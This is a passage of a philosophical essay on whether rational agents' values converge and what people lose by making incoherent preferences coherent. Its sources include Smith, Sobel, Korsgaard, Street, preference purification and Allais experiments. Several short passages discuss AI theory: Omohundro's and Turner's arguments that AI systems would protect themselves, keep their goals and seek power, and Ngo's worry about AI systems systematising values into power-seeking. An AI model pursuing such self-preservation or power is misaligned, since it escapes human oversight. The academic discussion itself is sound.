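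This accounts for preferences about drinks, but Sobel uses Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to show that it doesn't account for all preferences. Gibbard regards his dislike of spinach as a taste, so he is willing to eat it in any situation where he would like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be cruel. For Smith's agents to converge, they would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and share all their ideals.

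Sobel points out that full convergence leaves no room for personal ideals that have little to do with morality. One woman might want to dress fashionably even if she one day stops caring how she looks, while another treats clothes as a matter of taste. The first needn't think the second immoral or irrational. Under full convergence, though, a fully rational person couldn't choose what kind of person to be unless every other rational agent would make the same choice.

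Sobel also thinks that arbitrary desires can give people reasons. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and although he could have been just as rational with the opposite preference, he thinks that liking chocolate more is reason enough to choose it. On Smith's view, if fully rational agents turned out to disagree, Sobel would have no reason to choose chocolate, or even to avoid pain. Smith also argued that without convergence, people who discuss reasons would talk past one another, because each would mean reasons relative to himself. Sobel answers that two people can discuss a third person's reasons. If they disagree, they disagree about what she would want after proper deliberation, and one of them could be wrong.

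Sobel thinks that much of the moral agreement in history came from force, religious authority and persuasive speakers, or arose among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. To support his optimism about agreement, Smith needs cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree. Smith himself endorsed Parfit's view that belief in God held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics is still very young. That view gives a reason not to despair of future agreement, but it also makes past agreement poor evidence that future agreement will come.

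### Desires that reflection leaves apart

Hubin accepts that learning facts can change what a person wants for its own sake. A man who loves dangerous sports may try to lose that desire after learning how much they frighten his family. But he would do so only because he cares about his family, and another man might not care about his.

Reflection can widen people's sympathies. Hubin imagines two people who want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. If neither can find a relevant difference between a friend and a stranger, both may come to want everyone to flourish. He sees no reason to expect this of a person who wants others to suffer and die for its own sake. Making that desire more general would only lead the person to want more people to suffer and die. Real people with cruel desires may also have kinder ones that reflection can build on, but the agreement would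 then come from human nature, not reason.

Reflection might even make people disagree more. In Hubin's example, two people disagree slightly about how progressive income tax should be. As they learn more and work out their principles, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other a defender of laissez-faire.

A single person may also have several equally good ways to unify her desires. We can see this with Hubin's fruit, where changing two desires is enough to produce either of two tidy sets:

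| Fruit | Original desires | Berries only | All fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strawberries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raspberries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackberries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oranges | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tangerines | No | No | Yes |

Hubin's underdetermination thesis is that at least one set of desires can lead to two different coherent sets without any rational mistake. If he is right, even two agents who start with identical desires might not converge. We could choose between the two coherent sets if we already knew what was worth wanting. But Smith defines what is worth wanting as what fully rational agents would want, so he can't use it to decide how those agents should reason.

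### Smith changes his mind

Smith now says that the book's argument fails, for a reason close to Hubin's. He credits the explanation to the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian called Shinger and a contractualist called Shcanlon, who thinks that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another. Each considers the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and ends up with a stable and unified set of beliefs and desires.

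To show that at least one of them started from bad premises, we would have to know what is desirable, and on Smith's theory that depends on what ideal reasoners converge on. In the book he tried to disqualify anyone guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to define these faults without assuming which desires were correct.

Smith has also stopped claiming that every reason is independent of what people happen to want. Two ideal agents can lead very different lives because they want different things, and he now thinks this is part of what makes it possible to choose a life. He thereby concedes most of Sobel's point about ice cream, but he still holds that there are some desires every ideal agent must have.

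### Values from the nature of agency

Smith's new argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that some values or norms follow from what it is to be an agent. He starts from the fact that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite is better or worse as a parasite depending on how well it feeds off its host, and we can say so without approving of parasites. An agent is a being that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it wants, so a good agent is good at both. An ideal agent has these abilities fully and robustly, meaning it would keep them even if circumstances were somewhat different.

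The two abilities can conflict. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, describes an agent who wants to hold a certain belief. If he is good at getting what he wants, he will hold it even when the evidence is against it, and will be worse at knowing the world. A stronger desire not to interfere with his own thinking would prevent this. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, extends the idea in four steps:

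1. What an agent can know and do tomorrow depends partly on what it does today. It could deceive its later self, ruin its later plans or let its abilities decay.
2. If it avoids doing so only because it happens not to want to, its abilities are fragile. An ideal agent must therefore want to maintain its abilities and not to interfere with its later use of them.
3. It is vulnerable to other agents in the same way, since they could deceive it, obstruct it or fail to give it the help it needs.
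4. Its abilities are therefore robust only if it lives among other ideal agents, all of whom want every agent to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

Smith holds that ordinary people have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want them to do. Everyone therefore has a reason to help ensure that all agents can know the world and act on their desires, and a reason not to interfere. Beyond that, people have reason to do whatever they want. He counts the first two reasons as moral because they apply to a person whatever she desires. They protect every being with these abilities, including infants and many animals. On this view, Caligula would have reason to stop torturing people, however coherent his attitudes were.

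Smith admits that the content and weight of these reasons are vague. Causing extreme agony interferes with someone's agency and causing a barely noticeable pain doesn't, but there is no exact point between them where interference begins. When the reasons conflict, he recommends the option closest to the mix of helping, not interfering and living as one likes that would exist in a world where everyone is ideal. He expects people to need social rules to settle many of the details.

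The two principles often conflict. In one of Davis's examples, a person decides to take a drug that may damage his mind. Stopping him would interfere with his choice, but leaving him alone would fail to protect his future abilities. Davis argues for at least a presumption against interfering.

### From oneself to everyone

The philosopher Michael Bukoski has challenged several steps in the derivation. He objects, among other things, that being good of its kind doesn't always require a thing to last, since a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that a missile has finished its job when it hits the target, whereas an agent never finishes realising its desires. Nobody finishes caring for their friends, for example. This is a fair answer for most people, but it is less convincing for someone who wants only to finish building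 a cathedral and doesn't mind what happens to his abilities afterwards.

Bukoski also doubts the step from oneself to other people. A person who deceives her future self will hold the false belief herself, but if she deceives a stranger, she may never be affected. Lindeman answers that any agent might one day depend on any other, so an agent who harms a stranger may be harming someone it will need. She accepts that such dependence is often overwhelmingly unlikely, but thinks an ideal agent must be prepared for every possibility.

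A tyrant could reply that other people's benevolence protects him. He has reason to hope that they want to help him, but that reason doesn't require him to want to help them. Smith has said that it would be arbitrary to treat reliance on oneself differently from reliance on others. Bukoski suspects that Smith is assuming the moral impartiality he is supposed to prove, and this suspicion seems right in the tyrant's case.

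### Why be an agent?

David Enoch has raised an objection that applies to every version of constitutivism. Suppose Smith or Korsgaard proves that agents must have certain desires. Someone may still ask why he should be an agent, and say he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without those desires. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency.

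Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike chess because nobody can step outside it to ask whether it is worth taking part in. A chess player can stop and consider whether the game is worth playing, but considering reasons is itself an exercise of agency. Even a person contemplating suicide is weighing reasons for and against it. If the shmagent is really asking for a reason, he has already accepted the standards he says he doesn't care about.

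Enoch grants that we can't help being agents, but he thinks the standards of agency would have authority over us only if we had a reason to be agents. Someone who couldn't stop playing chess could still wonder whether winning mattered. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* denies that this further reason is necessary, and holds that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if they have no reason to be agents. That is plausible, because if every reason required another reason, nobody would ever have one.

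But this defence covers only the standards that belong to agency. Ferrero defines agency thinly, as the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. Caligula can do all of that without wanting to help anyone. If we made benevolence part of the definition, Caligula would not be an agent, and he could go on torturing people as a shmagent. Smith avoids this by making benevolence a standard for being a good agent instead of a condition for being an agent at all. Caligula is then a bad agent, but he can still ask why he should want to be a good one.

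The same question arises about coherence. *Rationality, Shmationality* extends Enoch's objection to cover constitutivist accounts of structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. If we tell the traveller that agents have transitive preferences, she can ask why she should care. We can at least answer that she is about to pay three cents for a ticket she already owns, but we have no such answer for Caligula, because he isn't about to lose anything he wants.

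### Korsgaard against Street

Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a person deciding what to do must value her own humanity if she is to value anything. When she notices a desire, she can step back from it and ask whether it is really a reason to act. To answer, she needs some idea of who she is, perhaps as a mother or a doctor, that makes some considerations matter to her. She needs such an identity because she is human, a reflective being who can't act without reasons, so Korsgaard takes her humanity to be the source of all her reasons. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, describes the view as holding that anyone who uses practical reason is committed to Kant's Categorical Imperative, the principle that we should act only in ways we could will everyone to act, and that specific duties follow from it.

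Korsgaard acknowledges that this part of her argument shows at most that each person must value their own humanity. She needs a further argument to show that they must also value the humanity of others. Without one, Caligula could value himself as a reflective being and go on torturing other people.

Street objects to Korsgaard's claim that an agent must value her own humanity, which she thinks can be read in two ways. It may mean that everyone has a reason to value humanity whatever their attitudes, but then Korsgaard has assumed the realism she wanted to avoid. Or it may be a point about the concept of an agent, like the point that a parent must have children. A being that valued nothing would then be making no mistake, because it would not be an agent, just as a childless woman isn't failing as a parent, because she isn't one. Street concludes that practical reason as such has no moral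 content, so a person's reasons can come only from the values she happens to start with.

A defender of Korsgaard can answer Street with an idea from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Someone who has an end should take the necessary means to it, and some means are necessary for every end. A person has to be alive to do anything, and even someone planning suicide has to survive until then. Every agent therefore has a reason to preserve her own ability to act, whatever else she wants. This is a good reply because it relies only on the principle about means and ends, which Street accepts. But it gives Caligula no reason to look after anyone's life except his own, unless he needs that person.

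Walden suggests that some of our reasons come from social customs, a source that both sides overlook. A man who has absorbed the custom of queuing doesn't seriously consider pushing to the front of a line. The custom shapes his reasoning, although it is neither a rule for all rational beings nor one of his personal values. If people's reasons depend partly on such customs, members of the same society may share more reasons than Street's description suggests. But customs vary between societies, so they can't produce agreement among all possible agents.

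### Wanting the same means

Gewirth's idea suggests a weaker kind of agreement, in which coherent agents have different final values but want many of the same means. Omohundro predicted that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. In the example about the sick stranger, suppose the benevolent agent needs $10,000 to pay a surgeon, while the cruel agent needs $10,000 to bribe the surgeon not to operate. Both want the money, even though they disagree about everything that could happen to the stranger.

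The AI researcher Alex Turner has tried to generalise the idea by counting preference orderings. Suppose the traveller comes to a fork. The left road leads only to Amsterdam, and the right road leads to an airport with flights to Bangkok and Cardiff. There are six ways to rank three cities without ties, and four of them put Bangkok or Cardiff first, so two thirds of the possible rankings favour the airport. If the airport had flights to 99 cities, the share would be 99%. Money and power are like the airport, because they keep many outcomes available.

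The result depends on how we count outcomes. If we count each of Amsterdam's five hotels as a separate outcome, there are seven outcomes in total, and the road to Amsterdam is best in five sevenths of the rankings. Counting rankings also weights them equally, although some values may be far more common than others. The twitching creature from the debate about AI is coherent even though it has no use for an airport.

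In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow considers agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that rationality alone would make them tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He doesn't find a similar tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. His results support part of Omohundro's prediction, but suggest we need to know more about an agent's desires and situation before concluding that it will want money.

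Agents who want the same means need not share any ends. Smith's ideal agents want other agents to have their abilities even when those agents are of no use to them, whereas an agent that wants others only as a means will stop caring about them once they are no longer useful. Wanting the same means can also cause conflict. If there is only one sum of $10,000, the benevolent and cruel agents will compete for it, like Sobel's two people who each want the larger slice of cake. If the surgeon offered to operate for nothing and refused all bribes, neither agent would need the money, but the benevolent agent would still want the stranger to recover and the cruel agent would still want him to die.

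## What could be lost in making a person's preferences coherent

Unlike the benevolent and cruel agents, who were coherent from the start, most people have incoherent preferences and would have to change some of them to become coherent. The axioms don't specify which preferences to change, so what a person loses depends on her choice.

### Several ways to break a circle

Suppose the traveller is choosing a city to live in. She cares about her family, her work and her friends, and each gives her a different ranking:

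| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Work | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Friends | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

When she compares two cities, she prefers the one that does better on two of the three considerations. She therefore prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her preferences form a cycle, though none of the comparisons was careless. She can break it by reversing any one of them:

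| Preference she reverses | New ranking | Consideration with the same ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam over Cardiff | Cardiff ≻ Bangkok ≻ Amsterdam | Family |
| Cardiff over Bangkok | Bangkok ≻ Amsterdam ≻ Cardiff | Work |
| Bangkok over Amsterdam | Amsterdam ≻ Cardiff ≻ Bangkok | Friends |

Whichever preference she reverses, she ends up ranking the cities as if she cared about only one thing.

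She could instead become indifferent between all three cities. Indifference between only two isn't enough, because if she were indifferent between Amsterdam and Cardiff but still preferred Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, transitivity would require her to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. But if she is indifferent between all three, a slightly cheaper flat in Bangkok decides where she lives. She could also treat Cardiff with Amsterdam on offer as a different outcome from Cardiff with Bangkok on offer. That lets her keep all three preferences, but it is hard to see why life in Cardiff should be worse because she could have lived in Amsterdam.

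Or she could score each city out of ten on every consideration and add up the scores. She would then have to decide how many points for friends make up for a lost point for family, which she didn't need to know when she chose by counting considerations.

Someone whose preferences form a cycle among three outcomes can make them coherent by reversing one preference or by becoming indifferent among all three. It isn't obvious how to measure which change is smaller, which makes it hard to follow the natural advice to change as little as possible. Reversal seems smaller because it alters one comparison instead of three, but indifference is smaller if we count only outright reversals. She also can't use the von Neumann–Morgenstern method to find her weakest preference, because it compares the gaps between outcomes only for people who are already coherent.

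*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes a way to select a ranking based on a person's past choices. For each choice, the method counts the rejected options that a ranking places above the chosen one, and it selects the ranking with the lowest total. Suppose the traveller has chosen Cardiff over Bangkok six times, Bangkok over Amsterdam four times, and Amsterdam over Cardiff once. The family ranking conflicts with one of her choices, the friends ranking with four and the work ranking with six, so the method selects the family ranking. But she may have chosen Amsterdam over Cardiff only once because only one employer ever offered her both.

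*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how Savage revised his own preferences after first reacting as most people do to a version of Allais's problem with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. To decide which preference to give up, he asked himself whether he would exchange a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he gave up his preference for a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000, and felt that he had corrected an error.

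Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage's extra question only added one more preference to an inconsistent set. Savage happened to trust that preference most. Someone who put more trust in the preference for the 10% chance could have used it to overrule the other two.

### Being of two minds

To become coherent, someone with a preferential gap has to add a preference he doesn't have. If Sartre's student decides that staying with his mother and going to war matter equally, then the offer of a warmer coat with one option is enough to decide where he goes. If he ranks one above the other, he has still put them on a single scale.

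*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives three reasons why someone might lack a common scale for comparing the things she values. She may not have had time to work one out, there may be no uniquely correct one, or she may think it wrong to use one. Some Kantians, for example, hold that treating a person as having a price violates that person's dignity. Someone who only lacked time loses nothing by working out a scale, but someone who thinks it wrong to use one would have to act against her principles.

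In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett defend ambivalence more generally. On their definition, a woman is ambivalent about having a child if she wants to have one, also wants not to, and doesn't judge either option better. A recovering addict who craves a drug but is sure he should refuse it isn't ambivalent, because he judges refusing to be better.

Their argument starts from the fact that having a child would be good in some ways and bad in others. It is fitting to want what is good, so it is fitting for her to want both to have a child and not to have one. If she felt only one of these desires, she would be missing something. Beliefs are different because no proposition is both true and false, while an option can be both good and bad. An option still can't be both best and not best.

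The axioms don't forbid conflicting desires, which this argument defends well. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a man who would like wine with dinner but has exercises to mark afterwards. The man ranks marking the exercises first, the wine second, and an evening with neither last. His ranking is complete, and he still sees what is good about the wine. Similarly, a woman who has decided that having a child would be better can still want to sleep through the night.

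Completeness is threatened by Feldman and Hazlett's further claim that it can be reasonable never to reach a verdict. They describe four situations in which it is:

- The options seem equally good. A coherent person can be indifferent here, so the axioms allow this.
- There seems to be no fact about which is better, because the values involved can't be compared. Completeness rules this out.
- She can't reasonably be expected to work out which is better. Decision theorists would tell her to estimate probabilities and compare expected values, but Feldman and Hazlett think some of our uncertainty is too vague for that.
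- The choice would change what she cares about, as having a child might, so she has no stable standard by which to judge it.

Feldman and Hazlett also reply to Harry Frankfurt, who held that ambivalence may sometimes be wise but is never desirable for its own sake. He contrasted it with being wholehearted, which means being clear about which of your desires you stand behind. If a woman becomes wholehearted by dismissing her wish for a child as something her parents pushed on her, she may still have the wish, but now it feels alien to her. Or if she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line, she betrays one by siding entirely with the other.

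Complete preferences don't have to be wholehearted, though. She could rank having a child first and still be committed to her independence. The real loss is for someone who has considered everything and still believes that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. If a preference is a judgement, she can complete her preferences only by making a judgement she doesn't believe. She doesn't need to do this to act, because she can toss a coin and stay ambivalent.

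### Fairness within one mind

A person might also care about how she makes decisions. In 2024 Anna Salamon, who works on AI safety, asked in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* whether every mind becomes a coherent expected utility maximiser once it is clever enough. She observed that people sometimes behave like one, for example by seeking power or protecting their goals from change. But she suspected that the VNM theorem, like a physics problem about a frictionless plane, rests on simplifications that don't always hold.

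One simplification is to assume that an agent can choose whatever it likes without losing control of itself. Rulers who choose unpopular policies sometimes lose power, and a person on a strict diet may find that another part of her takes over. Another simplification is to assume that nobody else responds to how an agent thinks, but a person can gain friends by adopting principles that they want her to follow. Salamon also suggested that a mind might be a society of smaller agents that stay together only while each is treated fairly. In that case, following the independence axiom could break up the society. She cited Garrabrant's work on the axiom.

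A commenter on her post replied that someone can care about all of this without being open to exploitation, so some utility function would still describe that person. This is true in many cases. For example, a woman who loves both painting and mathematics can divide her evenings between them and be coherent, because her utility function can give a balanced week a higher number than a week of either alone.

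The axioms restrict her only when she can't divide something. Suppose she has one free summer, which she can spend on either a painting trip or a mathematics course, and she thinks them equally good. She may want to toss a coin so that each interest gets a chance. Under Independence, she can't prefer the toss to simply choosing one, for the same reason the hospital manager can't. Like the manager, she can satisfy the axiom and still prefer the toss if she counts the fair draw as part of the outcome.

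A more basic difficulty is that a person may not be able to adjust one value by itself. According to *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025), no single concept, plan or piece of the brain makes up a human value. For example, someone who meets an old friend after many years may feel a moment of warmth that soon fades, because nothing draws her back into their old ways of being together. If tsvibt is right, a person can't simply move work above friends on a list. She would have to change habits and feelings that may also support things she wants to keep.

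### When a principle overrides the intuitions behind it

Some people who make their values coherent also want them to follow from a few general principles, an ideal called systematic unity. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to regard its values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. The agent has to trade off simplicity against preserving the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

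His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, including that it is good to be kind, fair and honest. They notice that most of these things make people better off, and come to care mainly about welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for itself may then decide that it matters only as a means and start lying whenever a lie would do more good, even though her belief in honesty was part of what drew her to utilitarianism.

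Ngo also describes how a value that doesn't fit can disappear. Suppose a man has ten moral convictions, and the principle "reduce suffering" accounts for nine of them. The tenth is that he should keep his promises to the dead. It looked no stranger than the others in a list of ten, but once he replaces the other nine with the principle, it looks like needless complexity, and he may drop it.

A commenter asked why anyone would agree to such a change. If you value three things for themselves, discovering a simple idea from which all three follow gives you no reason to care about that idea instead. You might use it as a shortcut, but you would check from time to time that it still served the original three. The commenter suggested that people who stop checking have drifted from their original values.

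Ngo answered that the original values are often too indefinite to preserve. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push someone into its path. The same people may also say that using a lever instead of your hands makes no moral difference, in which case they have no settled view to return to. He compared this to the loose idea people had before Darwin that animals suited their surroundings. Darwin's theory changed what that idea meant.

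This explains why people need some way to settle hard cases, but not why that method should change their minds about easy ones. Another commenter suggested adding an exception when two rules conflict, as chess players add exceptions to their own rules with experience. A person who does this can be fully coherent, like Hubin's man who wanted oranges but not tangerines. The loss of honesty therefore comes from pursuing unity, which the four axioms don't require.

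Ngo worries mainly about AI systems, which might start with a mixture of mostly acceptable values and systematise them badly. For example, a system that valued curiosity and access to more tools might end up valuing power over the world.

### Asking a better version of yourself

The traveller could ask what she would want if she were wiser, instead of choosing a repair herself. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a similar approach for all of humanity, in which a very powerful AI would follow our "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we hope to be. The AI would act where these improved wishes agreed, and people's wishes about how to extrapolate would count too.

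The proposal would protect people from changes to their preferences that they would reject on reflection. But it works only if there is a fact about what they would want on reflection. If the traveller's wiser self would choose Cardiff after thinking about her family first, and Bangkok after thinking about her work first, the proposal doesn't settle where she should live.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), the philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that a fully informed self is possible. To compare all the lives she could lead, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some of that knowledge depends on having a particular character. Perhaps she could appreciate life in a monastery only if she no longer wanted a career, and could appreciate the career only if she badly wanted it. She may be unable to hold both points of view at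 once. If she changed enough to do so, it isn't clear why her old self should take the new self's advice.

Joe Carlsmith argues for a related conclusion in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), that people sometimes have to decide what to care about because there is no answer to discover. A person can be idealised in many ways, which differ in what she learns, in what order, and in which changes count as improvements. These may lead to different values. We could let the ideal self choose the method, but we would already need a method to find out what that self would choose.

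### No hidden ranking

Economists face a smaller version of this problem when they try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug first and could sell it back, asked for a median of $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this which price is the mistake.

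Infante and colleagues use the name "preference purification" for attempts to remove such effects and recover a person's true preferences. Its best-known supporters are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*. They want to make people better off by each person's own standards, meaning the preferences that person would reveal with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

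To test this idea, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. Suppose he still finds neither better overall. He feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he gives in to it.

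A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must have a preference. SuperReasoner would then have to invent one, and we would have no grounds for saying that Joe had it all along. The argument assumes that full knowledge can fail to settle which option a person prefers. That seems right for cake and fruit, but not for every choice. When two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, as Infante and colleagues say.

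They apply the same criticism to a method for making medical decisions. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risk were inconsistent. Three economists proposed fitting the answers to a psychological model in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. The doctor then removes the distortion and maximises expected utility. This method implies that someone who made Allais's choices misjudged the probabilities. But people who face Allais's problem know the probabilities, because the experimenter tells them.

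The doctor still has to choose a treatment, and Infante and colleagues accept that she may tidy up the answers in this way. They call this "regularisation" and compare it to labour statistics that require one home address for every job seeker. A statistician has to pick an address for someone who has two, but she doesn't claim to have discovered where he really lives. The traveller could treat her own repair the same way, as a ranking she adopts to get on with her life.

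*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing structural rationality, which requires only that preferences fit together, from procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason. If purified preferences need only be structurally rational, economists don't have to imagine a perfect reasoner inside each of us. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help the traveller choose, because her three new rankings are equally coherent.

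### The cost of staying incoherent

A person can also lose something by leaving conflicts alone, especially if Street is right that our reasons come from our own judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of a woman at a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. She holds both judgements, rather than being undecided, and knows she can't have both dishes.

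On Street's account, if a person holds two judgements while fully aware that they contradict each other, neither is a genuine judgement, so neither gives her a reason. It follows that a diner with such judgements about the soup and the salad has no reason to order either, although either would make a good lunch.

Street can settle some conflicts by asking which judgement matters more to the person. Someone with a nut allergy may judge that she should eat a chili containing nuts, but she judges much more deeply that she should live a long life. This test can't settle the conflict about lunch, because those judgements are equally shallow. Street might say that the woman's reasons come from a separate judgement, that she ought to eat something. This requires the principle that if you ought to do something, you have a reason to take any means to it. But then anyone who ought to end their hunger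 has a reason to kill themselves, since that would end it, and most people would deny that they have even a slight reason to do that.

The example is meant as an objection to constructivism, and realists can say that the woman had good reasons for both dishes all along. But a constructivist who accepts the result has a strong motive to remove contradictions, since a person gains reasons by doing so. The same motive doesn't apply to filling gaps in preferences. Sartre's student hasn't judged both that he ought to stay and that he ought to go, so no contradiction cancels the reasons he has on each side.

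### Can you reason your way there?

Suppose the traveller decides that she should be coherent. Broome has asked whether people can reach coherence by reasoning, and Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turned his account into mathematics. Reasoning, for Broome, is a conscious process that takes a person from attitudes she has to a new one. If she intends to swim, and believes that she must undress to swim, she can conclude that she will undress. Let C be the set of all her attitudes. A rule of reasoning consists of a set of premises P and a conclusion c, and applying it gives:

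C ∪ {c} if C contains everything in P, and C otherwise

Such a rule can add an attitude but never remove one. Dietrich and colleagues prove that the effect depends on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Example | Can reasoning satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If you have certain attitudes, have a further one | Transitivity | Yes, without making a consistent person inconsistent |
| Don't hold certain attitudes together | Don't prefer X to Y and also Y to X | No |
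| Have at least one of several attitudes | Completeness | Only by rules that can create inconsistencies elsewhere |

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. From the first two preferences, she concludes by transitivity that she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. But she still prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, because she can't reason that preference away. If she keeps applying transitivity, she will prefer every city to every other city, and even to itself.

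Completeness causes a similar problem. Suppose someone has no preference between X and Y, but prefers Y to Z and Z to X. If she fills the gap with a rule of preferring X to Y, she creates a cycle.

Something other than conscious reasoning therefore has to remove the unwanted attitude. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that a preference may fade once a person has rejected the reasons for it, or that a consciously formed preference may displace an unconscious one. People may well become coherent in these ways, but they have less control over which preference they lose. This problem doesn't arise if reasoning can remove attitudes directly, as theories of belief revision allow, though the traveller would still have to choose which of the three to remove.

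### Looking more closely before choosing

People can benefit from examining their values even if they never make them fully coherent. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, a person should expect to do better by refining her view of her options before she acts. Their theorem concerns how much people can gain from reflecting on what they value, but it doesn't address repairing incoherence, because it assumes that the person already has a utility function.

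Suppose the traveller has become coherent, and her best option is moving to Cardiff, with a utility of 10. So far she has treated this as one option, but on reflection she might distinguish living near her brother from living by the sea, and find that one is worth 14 to her and the other 6. If she would otherwise have been equally likely to end up in either place, the average is still 10, but now she can choose the better one and get 14.

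In general, let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that she will assign to the two versions after reflection, and let q be the probability that the original option would have turned out to be the first version. Before she reflects, she doesn't know any of these numbers. The theorem says that

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂] = U(original option)

where E is the average over everything she might discover. The inequality holds because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, provided that both have some weight.

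The proof assumes that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. It also assumes that reflection takes no time or effort. If each round does take time or effort, and the rounds become less and less useful, she should continue only while the expected gain at least makes up for it. She must also be able to choose between the versions. If they were "Cardiff in a wet year" and "Cardiff in a dry year", knowing which she liked better wouldn't help her get it.

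The most important assumption is that a person's present valuation equals the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflection. This is reasonable for someone working out the details of commitments she already has, which is the kind of change London and Mohseni say they mean. It fails for someone who expects reflection to push her values in a particular direction. An honest woman who expects that studying more philosophy will make her a utilitarian who tells convenient lies can't use the theorem to show that she should study more. A woman who expects parenthood to change what she cares about also can't use it to decide whether to have a child.

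Closer attention can also resolve a dilemma without an exchange rate between values. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to tell a sick friend the truth about his illness, and scores her options separately for honesty and compassion:

| Option | Honesty | Compassion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say nothing | 2 | 6 |
| Tell him the truth | 8 | 4 |
| Tell him bluntly | 8 | 1 |
| Tell him gently and stay with him | 8 | 7 |

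At first she sees only the top two options, and each is better than the other in one respect. Then she distinguishes two ways of telling him and sees that the gentle way is better than silence in both respects. She can choose it without deciding how much compassion a gain in honesty is worth. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of producing such an option whenever the person's uncertainty allows for one, but the chance may be small. Sartre's student, for example, could think of a dozen ways to join the Free French and find that every one leaves his mother on her own.

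## Experiments on people and on language models

Savage changed one of his answers to Allais's problem and felt that he had corrected an error. But he was not a typical participant, because he had built a theory on the principle his original answers violated. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have shown other people their own incoherent choices and let them revise those choices.

### Arguing with people about their choices

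In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make a series of choices and then read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. He discussed the principles with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most of the choices fitted the principles either initially or after the discussion. Several later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally influenced the executives, since they could probably tell which answers he favoured.

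In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical problems like Allais's, showed them written arguments against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against independence more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as independence requires. So knowing which argument people find more convincing isn't enough to predict their choices.

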